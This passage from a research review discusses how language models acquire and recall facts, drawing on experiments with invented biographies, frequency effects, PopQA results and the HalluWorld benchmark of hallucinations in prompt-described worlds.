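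Some of the findings do seem to carry over. When Dang and colleagues repeated their main experiment with real facts from Wikidata, accuracy on the affected kind of question fell by 37% relative to the baseline, a smaller drop than with invented people but still a large one. Zucchet and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Chang and colleagues added facts to a large language model's training data. The probability of each fact rose a little each time it appeared in training and gradually declined in between. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 took such findings into account and matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

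Uneven frequency is harder to reproduce with a small set of biographies. Zucchet and colleagues varied how often each person appeared. Making some people more common shortened the plateau because the model developed its recall mechanism sooner, but it then learned facts about the rarer people more slowly.

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *PretrainRL* that common facts in real corpora make rare ones harder to learn. If "brand A's shoes are red" appears in a corpus a thousand times more often than "brand B's shoes are blue", a model may learn to answer "red" for any brand. Like the models on Zucchet and colleagues' plateau, it would have learned which answers are common but not which one belongs to each subject.

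The results with real facts are consistent with this account. On PopQA, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 16.3%, but the right answer was in a short list of its most probable answers for 37.1% of the questions. Further training on factual statements raised accuracy to 38.5%, and training that also reduced the probability of the model's most probable wrong answers raised it to 48.6%. However, nobody outside Qwen's developer can say which of these facts the original corpus contained, so the gains could reflect new learning as well as better recall. A correct answer may also be in the list because it is a common value that the model would give for any subject.

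A developer could remove this uncertainty by adding a few thousand invented biographies to a large model's pretraining corpus. Some would appear once and others hundreds of times, in varied wording, and some would lack an attribute. The facts would still be tidier than real ones, but the model would learn them alongside ordinary web text, and the developer would know exactly which invented facts the training data contained.

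### HalluWorld: invented worlds in the prompt

An invented world can be described in the prompt instead of the training data, as in *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026). Following the paper's own general definition, an answer counts as a hallucination if it is false in the world described. The benchmark has 839 questions about small grid worlds with doors, fires and floods, 350 about chess positions, and 529 about the records of software tasks in a Linux terminal. Programs determine the grid and chess answers from the state of the game, so nobody has to label them by hand.

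In the grid worlds, GPT-5.5 gave false answers to 0.4% of questions about what was directly visible and 25.3% of questions about cause and effect, such as what would happen after a certain action. Claude Opus 4.6 had rates of 3.7% and 20.1%.

These errors show how well a model reads and reasons about a situation, not whether it can recall one. Most would count as intrinsic hallucinations, because they conflict with the prompt. Training knowledge does affect 21 of the terminal questions, which test whether a model relies on what it has learned about a program when the terminal shows something different. To measure recall, an experimenter would have to train a model on descriptions of a grid world and then ask about that world without describing it in the prompt.
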